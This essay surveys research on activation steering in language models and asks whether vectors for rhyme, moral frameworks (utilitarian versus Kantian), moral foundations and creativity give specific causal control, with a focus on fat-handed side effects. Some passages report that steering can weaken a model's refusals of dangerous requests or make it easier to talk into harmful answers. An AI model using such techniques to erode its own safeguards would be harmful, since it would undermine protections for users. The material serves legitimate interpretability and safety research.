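Predicting a line's end word removes only a small part of the uncertainty about the line. Suppose the second line has eight tokens with an average uncertainty of 1.5 bits each, or 12 bits in total. If the first line leaves four equally likely rhyme words, naming the right one removes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The remaining 10 bits are equivalent to a choice among about 1,000 equally likely lines with that ending. A rhyming dictionary is enough to identify the rhyme family from the first line, so an explanation earns credit only for predicting the specific word, such as "night" rather than "light".

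Backward planning would make the end word more important. In the "-ight" example, steering replaced an abstract remark about joy with an image of golden light, so the choice of ending can affect what a line is about. Anthropic's researchers pointed out that the second line has to make sense as well as rhyme, and a plan for "rabbit" helps explain how the line does both. The plan doesn't explain why the model compared hunger to an animal, or show whether the comparison was a good idea.

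An intervention can put the intended word at the end of a line but leave the line making little sense. When the Anthropic researchers injected "green" into a verse about a bot named Claude, the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green." These studies mainly measured rhymes and word choices, not readers' opinions of the poems, and none of the interventions aimed at originality or style. TIME remarked that the carrot couplet would not win any poetry awards. A model could plan every rhyme and still write verse that is not creative in Boden's sense.

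## Precise causal control of moral reasoning

It is harder to confirm that a steering vector has made a model reason like a utilitarian than to confirm that an intervention has changed a rhyme, which researchers can check with a pronouncing dictionary. After the intervention, the model may weigh consequences more heavily, but it may also give more moral reasons of every kind, or just use the word "utilitarian" more often. To show precise causal control, researchers need evidence that separates these possibilities.

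### The parts of causal control

A component is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it eliminates the behaviour. The response is graded if stronger interventions have larger effects, at least within some range. An intervention is specific if it changes its target but not closely related alternatives.

An intervention can pass some of these tests and fail others. Shi steered Qwen2.5-7B along the direction that separates questions about consequences from questions about rules, and measured the odds of an approving answer against a disapproving one:

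| Part of control | Result for Shi's direction |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | On questions about permissible acts, adding the direction multiplied the odds of approval by about nine |
| Necessity | Removing the direction had almost no selective effect |
| Graded response | The effect grew up to a dose of about 14% of the hidden state's length and became erratic beyond it |
| Specificity | The direction raised approval for questions about rules and about consequences, whether the act was permissible or prohibited |

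The result for sufficiency is weaker than it looks. At a somewhat lower steering strength, two random vectors had 37% and 45% as much effect as Shi's direction, and steering raised the model's overall accuracy only from 61% to 65%.

Shi argues that the direction does more than make the model approve. On ten questions about a rule, steering corrected three wrong verdicts. On ten questions about the consequences of the same acts, where the correct answer was the opposite, steering changed no verdicts. But it shifted the odds by about as much as it had on the rule questions, and Shi suggests that the model was too confident in its answers about consequences for the shift to change them. A general push towards approval could have produced the same pattern.

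An explanation can fail the test of necessity and still be correct, because another part of the network may do the same job when the component is removed. Failing the test of specificity is more serious, because it suggests that the explanation mislabels what the component does.

### Interventions and fat hands

The philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation helps to show why specificity matters. On this theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* presents it, X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. A manipulation of X counts as an intervention only if it meets four conditions:

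1. It alone determines the value of X, overriding X's usual causes.
2. It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
3. It does not itself result from something that affects Y by another route.
4. It leaves the other causes of Y as they were.

The placebo effect violates the second condition. If patients recover because they expect a drug to work, giving them the drug changes their health without the drug itself doing anything.

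For a steering vector, X might be the model's use of utilitarianism, and Y might be the reasons in its answer. The third condition is easy to meet, because researchers usually fix the vector before they see the dilemma. Steering meets the first condition only approximately, because it adds to the hidden state, whereas patching replaces it. The second and fourth conditions are the hardest to meet, because nobody knows in advance everything a vector changes.

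An intervention is fat-handed if it changes both its target variable and another variable that affects the outcome, like a thick finger that presses two piano keys. This is sometimes unavoidable. Baumgartner and Gebharter's *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* gives the example of the mimosa, a plant whose movement consists partly in the release of potassium ions inside certain cells, so nobody can change the movement without changing something in the cells. The paper treats this kind of fat-handedness as part of the evidence that the cells belong to the mechanism. Similarly, any change in a model's reasoning must involve a change in its hidden states. Fat-handedness is harmful when a vector also changes something separate from the reasoning it is named after.

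Steering vectors for moral frameworks are at particular risk of capturing more than the intended difference. An instruction to apply utilitarianism differs from a neutral instruction in two ways, because it both calls for an ethical framework and specifies which one. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) points out that a vector built from the contrast between the two instructions combines both differences.

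### Calibrated steering between two frameworks

One way to avoid this problem is to contrast the frameworks with each other. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, did so in three older chat models: Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Yi-1.5 6B. They assumed that utilitarian and deontological reasoning pass through some of the same attention heads and then diverge in the feed-forward blocks. Their method has six steps:

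1. **Find the heads.** They trained a probe on the output of every attention head to predict the labels in a dataset of moral questions, once for its utilitarian questions and once for its deontological ones. They kept the heads whose probes predicted well.
2. **Find the feed-forward units.** A feed-forward block contains thousands of units, each sensitive to a particular direction in its input. For each framework, Yuan and colleagues took the vector that the model uses to score the first token of the framework's name, and kept the units most closely aligned with it.
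3. **Find the branch points.** These are the layers in which the two frameworks share at least one head but do not have identical sets of units.
4. **Block one branch.** To favour utilitarianism, they recalculated the units that belonged only to deontology as if the shared heads had contributed nothing to their input. The other units kept their normal values.
5. **Extract two directions.** They ran the model on about 14,000 personal conflicts from Reddit, blocking first one branch and then the other. At each branch point, they looked for a direction u along which the hidden states varied much more in the utilitarian runs than in the deontological ones, and a direction d for which the reverse was true.
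6. **Calibrate.** The user chooses a weight for each framework, and the two weights add up to 1. At every token, the method makes the smallest change to the hidden state that satisfies

position along d − position along u = log(weight of deontology ÷ weight of utilitarianism)

If utilitarianism has a weight of 80%, the right-hand side is log(0.2 ÷ 0.8) ≈ −1.39, so the hidden state must lie 1.39 units further along u than along d. If the weights are equal, it must lie equally far along both. These weights define in advance how utilitarian the output should be, unlike an ordinary steering strength, which has no natural scale.

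The first step is open to doubt because the dataset's utilitarian questions ask which of two situations is more pleasant, so a head that predicts the answers may represent pleasantness rather than utilitarianism. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* also found that probes for moral frameworks depend partly on surface features of the question templates. The edits are also not confined to a few places, since 25 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 qualified as branch points.

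Yuan and colleagues tested the method on 495 other conflicts. The prompt asked for a verdict and then a one-sentence reason starting with "From a", followed by the name of a framework. Immediately after "From a", they measured

utilitarian share = probability of "utilitarianism" ÷ (probability of "utilitarianism" + probability of "deontology")

using the first token of each name. Blocking a branch, without the calibration, had these effects on the average share:

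| | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Yi-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62% | 81% | 58% |
| Deontological branch blocked | 84% | 61% | 89% |
| Utilitarian branch blocked | 20% | 15% | 16% |

Five of the six interventions worked as intended. In Vicuna, however, blocking the deontological branch made the model less utilitarian.

Calibration gave finer control. In Llama 2, the average share was within five percentage points of the requested weight at all eleven settings from 0% to 100%. The largest errors were 14 points in Vicuna, which needed blocking as well as calibration, and 20 points in Yi-1.5. Writing the weights into the prompt worked almost perfectly at 0% and 100% but poorly in between. When Llama 2 was prompted for 40% utilitarianism, the share was about 10%. Steering mostly preserved the models' performance in arithmetic, trivia and translation, although Vicuna and Yi-1.5 got noticeably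 worse when the weight on utilitarianism was close to zero.

### Limits of reading the framework's name

These results are good evidence of a graded response, but only in which framework the model names. The measure also cannot show whether the model has become more likely to name both frameworks. For example, the utilitarian share rises from 50% to 67% if the probability of "utilitarianism" rises from 10% to 30% and that of "deontology" rises from 10% to 15%. The test is also somewhat circular, because Yuan and colleagues used the framework names both to choose the feed-forward units and to measure success.

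Another difficulty is that the model gives its reason after its verdict. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a range of models more than 600 trolley problems. The models' reasoning before a decision was mostly deontological, while their explanations afterwards appealed more to consequences. The framework a model names after its verdict may therefore have had little influence on that verdict.

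Yuan and colleagues asked annotators whether the justification fitted the named framework in 100 generated sentences from each of two models. The annotators judged that it did in 81% of cases for Llama 2 and 85% for Vicuna. But a model that has just written "From a utilitarian perspective" is likely to continue with a utilitarian reason, whatever made it choose those words. Steering might change only the name, which would then influence the reason that follows, as an instruction in the prompt would.

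In a test that did not involve the names, Yuan and colleagues also asked Llama 2 to choose between never violating individual rights (option A) and maximising overall welfare (option B). It chose welfare 88% of the time with a utilitarian weight of 80%, and 35% of the time with a weight of 40%. This is their best evidence that steering affects more than a word. However, they repeated a single general question, always with welfare as option B, and did not ask the model to apply its choice to a dilemma.

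### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun scored the reasoning itself, and they compared a steering vector for Kantian deontology with one built in the same way for utilitarianism. Researchers typically compare a steering vector with no steering and with random vectors, but a vector that encourages every kind of ethical reasoning would outperform both. An effect that the deontology and utilitarianism vectors produce equally cannot count as control of one framework in particular.

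They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B. They gave each model 64 dilemmas, each with a neutral instruction to decide and explain, and again with an instruction that defined one of the frameworks. Each time, they recorded the hidden state after layer 20 of 32 at the end of the prompt. They turned the differences between the two states into vectors of length 1 by three methods: averaging them, finding their main direction, and training a classifier to separate the two sets of states. The three methods produced nearly the same directions.

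They added these vectors while the models answered dilemmas that had not been used to build the vectors. Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, then scored every answer for both frameworks. For each framework, it gave 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: the moral standard used, its application to the situation, and the support it gave the conclusion. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1. An answer earned no points just for naming a framework or reaching the verdict that the framework supports.

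Xu and Sun define two quantities:

selectivity = change in the target framework's score − change in the competing framework's score

specificity = target's score with the target's vector − target's score with the competing vector

In one dilemma, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. Without any intervention, OLMo's answer scored 0.83 for both the Kantian and utilitarian frameworks. When the prompt named Kantian deontology, the Kantian score rose to 1 and the utilitarian score fell to 0, so the selectivity was (1 − 0.83) − (0 − 0.83) = 1. Under both steering vectors, the scores stayed at 0.83 and the answers were almost identical, so the specificity was zero.

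Xu and Sun average the specificity over the two frameworks in case one vector is stronger than the other. Suppose the Kantian vector raises both scores by 0.10 and the utilitarian vector raises both by 0.04. The specificity is then 0.06 for the Kantian framework and −0.06 for the utilitarian one. The average is correctly zero, because neither vector raises its own framework's score more than the other framework's.

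Before the test, the researchers set 1/12 (about 0.083), or half a rubric point, as the smallest useful difference. Because failing to find a difference would not show that there was none, they tested whether the data could rule out an average specificity that large. The data ruled it out in all three models, for every vector type at both positive doses. The upper limits of the estimates were between 0.02 and 0.05, whereas the selectivity of prompting was between 0.74 and 0.98. Prompting raised one framework's score and lowered the other's, while the two vectors moved each score by nearly the same amount. At the higher dose, 5% to 31% of the matched answers were identical word for word, so their specificity must be zero under any scoring system.

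The first test used only eight dilemmas, but Xu and Sun repeated it for the averaged vectors on 24 more and got the same result. The scoring is a greater weakness. None of the vectors scored by a second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was specific either, but its Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first judge's (0.22 to 0.34), and no people scored the answers independently. This hardly affects the finding that prompting separates the frameworks, because that effect is so large, but it makes small differences between vectors less certain.

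### The geometry of the two vectors

The hidden states suggest why the vectors are interchangeable. Any two vectors can be written in terms of what they share and how they differ:

Kantian vector = s + d

utilitarian vector = s − d

Here s is half the sum of the two vectors, and d is half the difference between the Kantian and the utilitarian vector. If both vectors have length 1, then s and d are at right angles, and their squared lengths add up to 1. When the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is c,

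squared length of s = (1 + c) ÷ 2

squared length of d = (1 − c) ÷ 2

Xu and Sun measured average cosines of 0.85 to 0.90. At a cosine of 0.875, the shared part of a unit-length vector has a squared length of 0.9375 and the specific part 0.0625, so the specific part has a length of 0.25. Adding the Kantian vector therefore moves the hidden state only a quarter as far along the direction that separates the frameworks as adding a vector of the same length in that direction alone. Quadrupling the Kantian vector's length would make up for this, but it would also quadruple the shared part.

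The shared part resembles the change produced by telling the model to apply an ethical framework without specifying which one. It is less similar to the change produced by adding a non-moral paragraph of the same length, so prompt length alone does not explain it. Vectors for three other moral theories also contain much of it. It is not specific to ethics, since the component shared by the vectors for an economic and a legal perspective has a cosine of about 0.7 with it. In Woodward's terms, the intervention is fat-handed because it changes this shared part as well as the intended variable, and most of its effect comes from the shared part.

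To confirm that a steering vector could pass the test, Xu and Sun repeated it with an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. The cosine between these two vectors was only 0.2 to 0.5, so the specific part made up 25% to 40% of the squared length. The table compares the two pairs at twice their natural length, meaning twice the average difference between the hidden states with and without the instruction.

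| | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tones: selectivity of prompting | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Tones: specificity of the vectors | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Frameworks: selectivity of prompting | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Frameworks: specificity of the vectors | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Each tone vector moved the answers towards its own tone, and all three tone pairs exceeded the margin of 1/12. Only OLMo's framework pair exceeded it, at a dose that damaged the quality of the model's answers. Even then, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian one lowered it more.

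### Edits at a single site

The obvious remedy is to discard s and steer along d, the direction that separates the frameworks. At its natural length, d recovered only about a tenth of the selectivity of prompting, about as much as a random vector as long as the original framework vectors. Lengthening d recovered between a quarter and four tenths before the answers became noticeably less coherent or accurate. Random vectors of similar length recovered at most an eighth. Steering along d therefore gives some control, but much less than a sentence in the prompt.

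Xu and Sun also found that adding s alone moved the answers towards Kantian reasoning, by a seventh to a third of the selectivity of prompting. Random vectors had a similar but generally smaller effect, and the difference between s and random vectors was clear only in OLMo. The shift does not affect the averaged specificity, because both frameworks' vectors contain s, but a researcher who tested only the Kantian vector could mistake the shift for success.

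The vectors might have failed because they were averages over many dilemmas. Xu and Sun therefore took the difference between the hidden states for the two framework instructions on the dilemma the model was about to answer. This did no better than the averaged vectors.

They then replaced the final prompt token's hidden state, in every layer, with the one produced by a framework instruction. This made the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer exactly match those under that instruction. But the patches for the two frameworks often led to the same complete answer, and their specificity was at most 2% of the selectivity of prompting. This is probably because the model keeps attending to the instruction's tokens as it writes, and in the patched run those tokens still belong to the neutral instruction. As with rhymes in most models, the last position before the output contains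 relevant information but has little control over what follows.

### How far the two studies conflict

Yuan and colleagues report close control of moral reasoning and Xu and Sun report almost none, but the two studies tested different things. Xu and Sun's main result concerns vectors that contrast a framework with a neutral instruction. Yuan and colleagues contrasted the frameworks with each other, which removes much of what the frameworks share. They also used older models, edited most of the layers, adjusted the edit at every token and measured a different outcome.

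Xu and Sun's experiments with d are closer to the earlier method, and they found partial control. They describe d as the kind of direction that Yuan and colleagues extract, but they calculated it from averages, whereas Yuan and colleagues removed the averages and then compared variances. Xu and Sun also added d at one layer. Their experiments did not replicate the original method, which might do better on Xu and Sun's rubric.

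The difference in measures probably explains much of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which extracted directions from explicit framework prompts and edited only one layer, and it still raised Llama 2's utilitarian share from 15% to 84%. Changing which framework a model names seems fairly easy, but Xu and Sun found it hard to change the model's reasons when it didn't have to name one. The studies also used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

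Contrasting moral frameworks with each other may not be enough to isolate one of them. Xu and Sun cite earlier work by Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan on eleven models and six moral systems, in which directions from such contrasts could still substitute for one another. So far, Yuan and colleagues have shown calibrated control over which framework a model names and some influence on the principle it endorses. To show specific control of moral reasoning, researchers would have to test the edits used by Yuan and colleagues on free-text answers that need not name a framework, and score both frameworks separately.

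### From control to explanation

Someone could control a model's moral reasoning perfectly without being able to explain it. The most precise method in either study is writing a framework's name in the prompt, which requires no knowledge of hidden states. Brewers controlled fermentation long before anyone knew what yeast was. A steering vector gets closer to the mechanism because it acts inside the network, but the researchers who make it may still not know which later computations it affects.

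People can also understand what they cannot control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the tides, which the moon's gravity causes although nobody can move the moon. Woodward's theory allows for this because it is about what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone can carry one out. Researchers can change any number in an open model, so it is more reasonable to expect control from them than from astronomers. But a mechanism may be spread over many tokens and layers, so that no single vector controls it, even if researchers know how it works.

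Interventions still matter because they can separate explanations that fit the same observations, as with the probe that relied on the presence of a child. They can do this even when they fail to control the model. Before patching the final prompt token in every layer, Xu and Sun wrote down what each outcome would mean. Recovering at least half of prompting's selectivity would mean that their earlier edits had failed because they changed too few layers, and recovering no more than a tenth would mean that they had edited the wrong position. The patch recovered almost nothing, which is evidence that the choice of framework depends on the instruction's own tokens. What the model computes at those tokens remains unexplained.

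## What the side effects of steering show

Xu and Sun's vectors for two rival moral theories had nearly the same effects, which is good evidence that neither vector deserved its name. It is harder to know what to conclude when steering changes something that isn't a rival of the target. Suppose a vector labelled "care" makes a model more likely to approve of stealing medicine for a dying child, as intended, but the model also starts to answer dangerous requests that it used to refuse. There are at least three readings of this side effect:

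- The name is wrong. The vector makes the model more agreeable, which leads it both to approve of the theft and to answer the dangerous request.
- The name is right, and care is connected to refusal in this model. A stronger representation of people's needs also makes the model more inclined to help whoever is asking.
- The state is unnatural. The vector pushes the hidden states to values that never occur in ordinary use, where the model's behaviour reveals little about how it normally makes moral judgements.

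If steering has a side effect because the steered representation was named wrongly, the explanation is wrong too. If the side effect reflects a real connection within the model, the explanation is correct but incomplete. If steering put the model in an unnatural state, the experiment gives little evidence either way.

### Telling the readings apart

A researcher can separate these readings by steering within the natural range of hidden states, and by using wording instead of steering to change the model's concern for care or its agreeableness. The results should differ as follows:

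| Experiment | Wrong name | Real connection | Unnatural state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer, but keep the hidden states within their natural range | Refusals still weaken | Refusals still weaken | Refusals recover |
| Don't steer, but use wording that raises concern for care | Refusals stay the same | Refusals weaken | Refusals stay the same |
| Don't steer, but use wording that makes the model more agreeable | Refusals weaken and approval of the theft rises | Approval of the theft need not rise | Neither need change |

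Sauter and Schirmer wrote variants that describe victims' suffering more vividly, and these could guide the wording of the prompts for the second experiment. Changing the wording can change several things at once, so the researcher would need more than one version. A side effect can also have several causes, in which case each experiment will explain only part of it.

Interventions can easily push hidden states outside their natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the natural ones fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of the natural state (1, 0) into the natural state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc, although each coordinate is normal on its own. Grant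 and colleagues also tested three common kinds of intervention on real models, including adding a difference between averages, and all three moved the hidden states away from their natural distribution.

Steering can move hidden states away from those that natural inputs produce. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs don't use. Those pathways can produce the behaviour the researcher expected, so a successful intervention doesn't show that the hidden states were natural.

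*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) provides a method for running the first experiment in the table. Ordinary steering moves a hidden state in a straight line, whereas manifold steering moves it along a curved surface fitted to the natural states. If refusals weaken only on the straight path, the unnatural states on that path are probably responsible.

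An easier check is to reverse the vector. If care is connected to refusal, reducing care should increase refusals, at least at low strengths. If refusals change in the same direction whether the vector is added or subtracted, that suggests disruption. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found this pattern with a vector for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. On a scale from 0 to 4, a judge model's average score for hallucination was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the vector.

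### Steering along moral foundations

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive experiments on moral foundations. They studied 14 models and five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they averaged a model's hidden states over about 200 one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. They then subtracted the average over scenarios in which someone breaks only a social convention.

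They added the resulting vector at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, at seven strengths from −20% to +20% of the typical length of a hidden state. They then measured the model's expected rating, from 1 to 5, on the questionnaire items for the same foundation. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating rose almost linearly with steering strength, with an R² of at least 0.90. The slopes differed a good deal. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the slope for care was almost six times the slope for authority.

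These results are weaker evidence than they look because Yu and colleagues tried every layer and, among those with a straight, rising response, kept the one with the steepest slope. The figure of 68 therefore means that nearly every combination had at least one such layer. Almost any smooth response also looks straight over a small enough range. Running the same search with random vectors would show how often chance produces an equally good layer.

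Yu and colleagues recorded only the rating for the foundation they were steering. A vector that raised all five ratings would have passed this test, as would one that made the model choose higher numbers whatever the question. This matters particularly for loyalty and authority, which the models barely separate. The experiment shows a graded response, but without a competing target it doesn't show that the response is specific to the steered foundation.

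### When theory predicts the side effect

Yu and colleagues also tested whether steering changed answers to other questionnaires. For this test, they built a new vector by subtracting the average hidden state for authority from the average for care. Given how values and political views go together in people, steering towards care should strengthen benevolence and universalism, the two values in Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values that concern the welfare of others. It should also weaken two other values in the theory, tradition and conformity, and make the model describe itself as more liberal.

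| Outcome | Predicted change | Models that changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Up | 11 of 14 |
| Benevolence | Up | 11 of 14 |
| Self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence combined) | Up | 10 of 14 |
| Tradition | Down | 11 of 14 |
| Conformity | Down | 10 of 14 |
| Conservation (tradition, conformity and security combined) | Down | 11 of 14 |
| Political self-description | More liberal | 4 of 14 |

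The six value outcomes changed as predicted in 64 of 84 cases, or 76%. However, two of the six are combinations that include the others, so the 84 cases amount to far fewer independent tests. Eight models changed as predicted on all six outcomes, while three did so on two or fewer. The fitted changes were also small, never more than about a quarter of a point on a six-point scale even at the strongest setting.

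Steering was expected to make the models more liberal, but only four of the 14 moved that way. Six became more conservative and four hardly changed. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is a noisy measure and that chat training discourages models from stating political positions. But chat training can't explain the result for four of the six models that became more conservative, because they are base models, which have had no chat training.

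The changes in values could confirm the explanation or show poor specificity. Cronbach and Meehl's idea of a network of expected relations supports the first interpretation. Yu and colleagues also point out that most of the failures occurred in models that were hard to steer in the main experiment, as one would expect if the effect on values depended on the effect on moral foundations.

I would be a mistake, though, to count every predicted change as confirmation.

 

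A correlation between two values in people doesn't show that changing one changes the other. A different name for the vector might predict the same changes, since a vector for friendliness as opposed to formality could plausibly raise benevolence and lower conformity too. Some of the changes may not be side effects, because statements about authority and about conformity both concern obedience and may measure much the same thing.

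A predicted side effect is good evidence for a vector's name only if rival names don't predict it and outcomes that should stay the same according to theory do. Yu and colleagues scored ten basic values but report results for only four and two combinations. The changes in values are therefore modest convergent evidence that the vector has something to do with care and authority, but specificity remains untested.

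Steering can also have different side effects in different models. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models to hallucinate less and measured their agreement with political opinions. The effect ranged from a 25% shift to the right to a 28% shift to the left, depending on the model. The two behaviours may really be connected within each model, but human psychology can't explain why the direction differs between models. Suppressing refusal also made the models up to 26% worse at commonsense moral judgements.

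### Why capability tests are not enough

Researchers often check for side effects with a general test of ability. Yu and colleagues used 2,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. In the 11 models they checked, steering lowered scores by at most 2.25 percentage points within the main range of strengths, and by up to 5.2 points at twice the maximum strength. They did not measure changes in refusal, bias or toxicity.

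Raj studied the trade-off between changing behaviour and preserving capability in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The seven behaviours included flattery, refusal and hallucination, but no moral judgements. For each behaviour, Raj chose the steering strength that changed it most without lowering the score on any of three tests of knowledge and reasoning by more than a fixed number of points, then tested that setting on new questions. With a 1-point limit, only 9 of 24 settings (37.5%) still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 (72.7%) did, and with a 5-point limit, 43 of 56 (76.8%) did. The changes in behaviour carried over almost perfectly to the new questions, so the main difficulty was preserving capability, although the 1-point limit is also hard to confirm with samples of this size.

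Other abilities declined even when steering stayed within the limit on three tests. At the 3-point setting, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, though the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and this loss closely tracked the strength of steering (a rank correlation of 0.82), which is consistent with steering producing unnatural states.

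Disruption can't explain the intended effects, however. Raj compared the steering vectors with random ones that disturbed the model's answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount, and the random vectors hardly changed the target behaviour. This control is useful but not demanding, because, as *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) points out, random directions are nearly all at right angles to the target. Vectors built from the same examples with randomly reversed labels have the opposite problem, because they often still point partly towards the target.

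Capability can also stay the same while other behaviour changes a great deal. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that steering against hallucination during training left MMLU scores and coherence almost unchanged in three models. But it cut the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points, far more than it reduced hallucination. When a side effect is this much larger than the intended effect, the steering direction's name is probably wrong or too narrow.

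Some side effects come from a component of the vector that the target behaviour doesn't need. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), even a vector for conciseness made a model easier to talk into harmful answers, and a modified vector reduced such side effects while preserving the intended effects. If researchers can remove a side effect this way, the target behaviour doesn't depend on it, and the original vector was fat-handed, meaning that it changed more than its target.

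### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) made a much broader set of measurements in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built steering vectors for 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5 7B, and 47 to 52 of the vectors worked in each model. They applied each working vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, and another language model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each vector and behaviour, the slope of the score against steering strength gave one entry in a matrix of effects.

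None of the 67 behaviours is a moral verdict, but some are related to morality:

| Relation to morality | Examples |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Detecting harmful intent, refusing risky requests, withholding dangerous details, asking for no more personal data than necessary |
| Concern for others | Empathy, calming an angry user, recognising when somebody needs a human expert |
| Honesty | Disclosing uncertainty, correcting misconceptions, admitting mistakes |
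| None | Using analogies, writing software tests, following a format, adding humour |

Even the related behaviours are only loosely connected to moral judgement. The empathy score, for example, depends on whether an answer acknowledges the user's feelings, which a model can do without judging anything right or wrong.

Depending on the model, 33% to 50% of the tested pairs had a statistically significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. A random vector changed scores by only about 0.007 points. In the smaller Gemma model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine. Most effects grew roughly in proportion to steering strength, and Ong and colleagues used only strengths at which the text stayed fluent. This makes unnatural states a less likely explanation for most of the effects, but doesn't rule that explanation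 out.

Where two behaviours affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Steering towards thoroughness made the smaller Gemma model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Anyone explaining a connection between two behaviours in a model therefore has to state which one influences the other, and how.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. It ran from short, minimal answers to fuller ones with more initiative, examples and step-by-step guidance. In research on moral reasoning, a vector that only makes answers fuller could therefore raise the scores for every moral framework if the rubric gives points for applying a principle and supporting a conclusion. For four core safety behaviours in the Gemma models, the pattern accounted for a little over 40% of the squared size of the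 significant effects, compared with about 70% overall.

### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast the matrix without steering. From ordinary text, they trained a probe for each behaviour and a linear map that predicts the hidden state a few layers later from the hidden state at the layer where steering takes place. Their forecast is

predicted side effect = (map × steering vector) · probe for the other behaviour

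The map estimates how the vector changes by the later layer, and the product with the probe measures how far that change points towards the other behaviour. This forecast can depend on which behaviour the researcher steers, whereas the angle between two steering vectors is the same either way.

For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50% to 58%. But predicting the direction from the angle between the two steering vectors was nearly as accurate, at 66% to 75%, and the difference could be due to chance. A simple average of how much the affected behaviour changed under other vectors predicted the size of an effect better than the method did.

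Much of the error came from the probes. When Ong and colleagues fitted new probes to the changes that steering had caused, the rank correlation with the measured effects in the smaller Gemma model rose from 0.33 to 0.65, even for vectors left out of the fitting. Evidently, the directions that reveal a behaviour in ordinary text do not always produce it under steering.

Ong and colleagues want to help developers decide what to check before they use a vector. Forecasting side effects could also become a standard for explanations, since an adequate explanation of a component should predict what else will change when somebody steers it. This standard combines prediction with control, and a researcher can't meet it just by finding a vector that works. She also has to choose between possible names for the vector in advance. If the "care" vector really makes the model agreeable, it should also make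 the model accept a user's false claim about geography, which we wouldn't expect if the vector increased the model's concern for care.

One objection is that predicting an effect is not enough to explain it well. Ong and colleagues' method consists of linear regressions and does not identify a mechanism, and the average that best predicts the size of an effect does not take the steered component into account.

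Successful forecasts may not be necessary either. Pharmacologists could correctly explain how ACE inhibitors lower blood pressure before anyone knew the drugs often cause a cough. Similarly, a correct account of how a model reaches moral verdicts might not cover everything else that uses the same component. And when a side effect comes from putting the model in states it doesn't normally enter, forecasting it requires a theory of how the model behaves in those states, which isn't part of explaining its moral judgements.

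These objections count against requiring an explanation to predict every side effect, but not against a narrower requirement. An explanation should predict the direction of changes in behaviours that its terms bear on, name some closely related behaviours that should stay the same, and predict side effects better than the angle between vectors does. For the "care" vector, a researcher might predict that steering within the natural range will make the model rate cruelty more harshly, leave its ratings of disobedience unchanged, and make it no more likely to accept false claims. If any of these predictions is wrong, she has reason to doubt that "care" is the right name for the vector. If the model also starts to use more analogies, this only shows that her explanation is incomplete.

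## Causal control of creative writing

A "creativity" vector is harder to test than a "care" vector. Researchers can predict that a "care" vector will lead to particular verdicts, such as harsher ratings of cruelty, but there is no particular story that a "creativity" vector should make the model write.

### Control over a distribution of texts

Given a prompt and a temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less probable), a model defines a probability distribution over texts. An intervention on the model changes this distribution. Researchers can sample texts with and without the intervention and calculate, for any property they can score,

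shift = average score with the intervention − average score without it

An intervention gives precise control over a property if it shifts that property by the intended amount and leaves the distribution of other properties unchanged. For originality, these other properties include length, vocabulary, genre and coherence. Checking this requires comparing whole distributions, not just averages, because an intervention that lengthened half the stories and shortened the other half could leave the average length the same.

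Steering can cause large unintended changes. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), strong steering towards compassion lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. A reader who mistakes length for compassion would overestimate how much the vector increases compassion.

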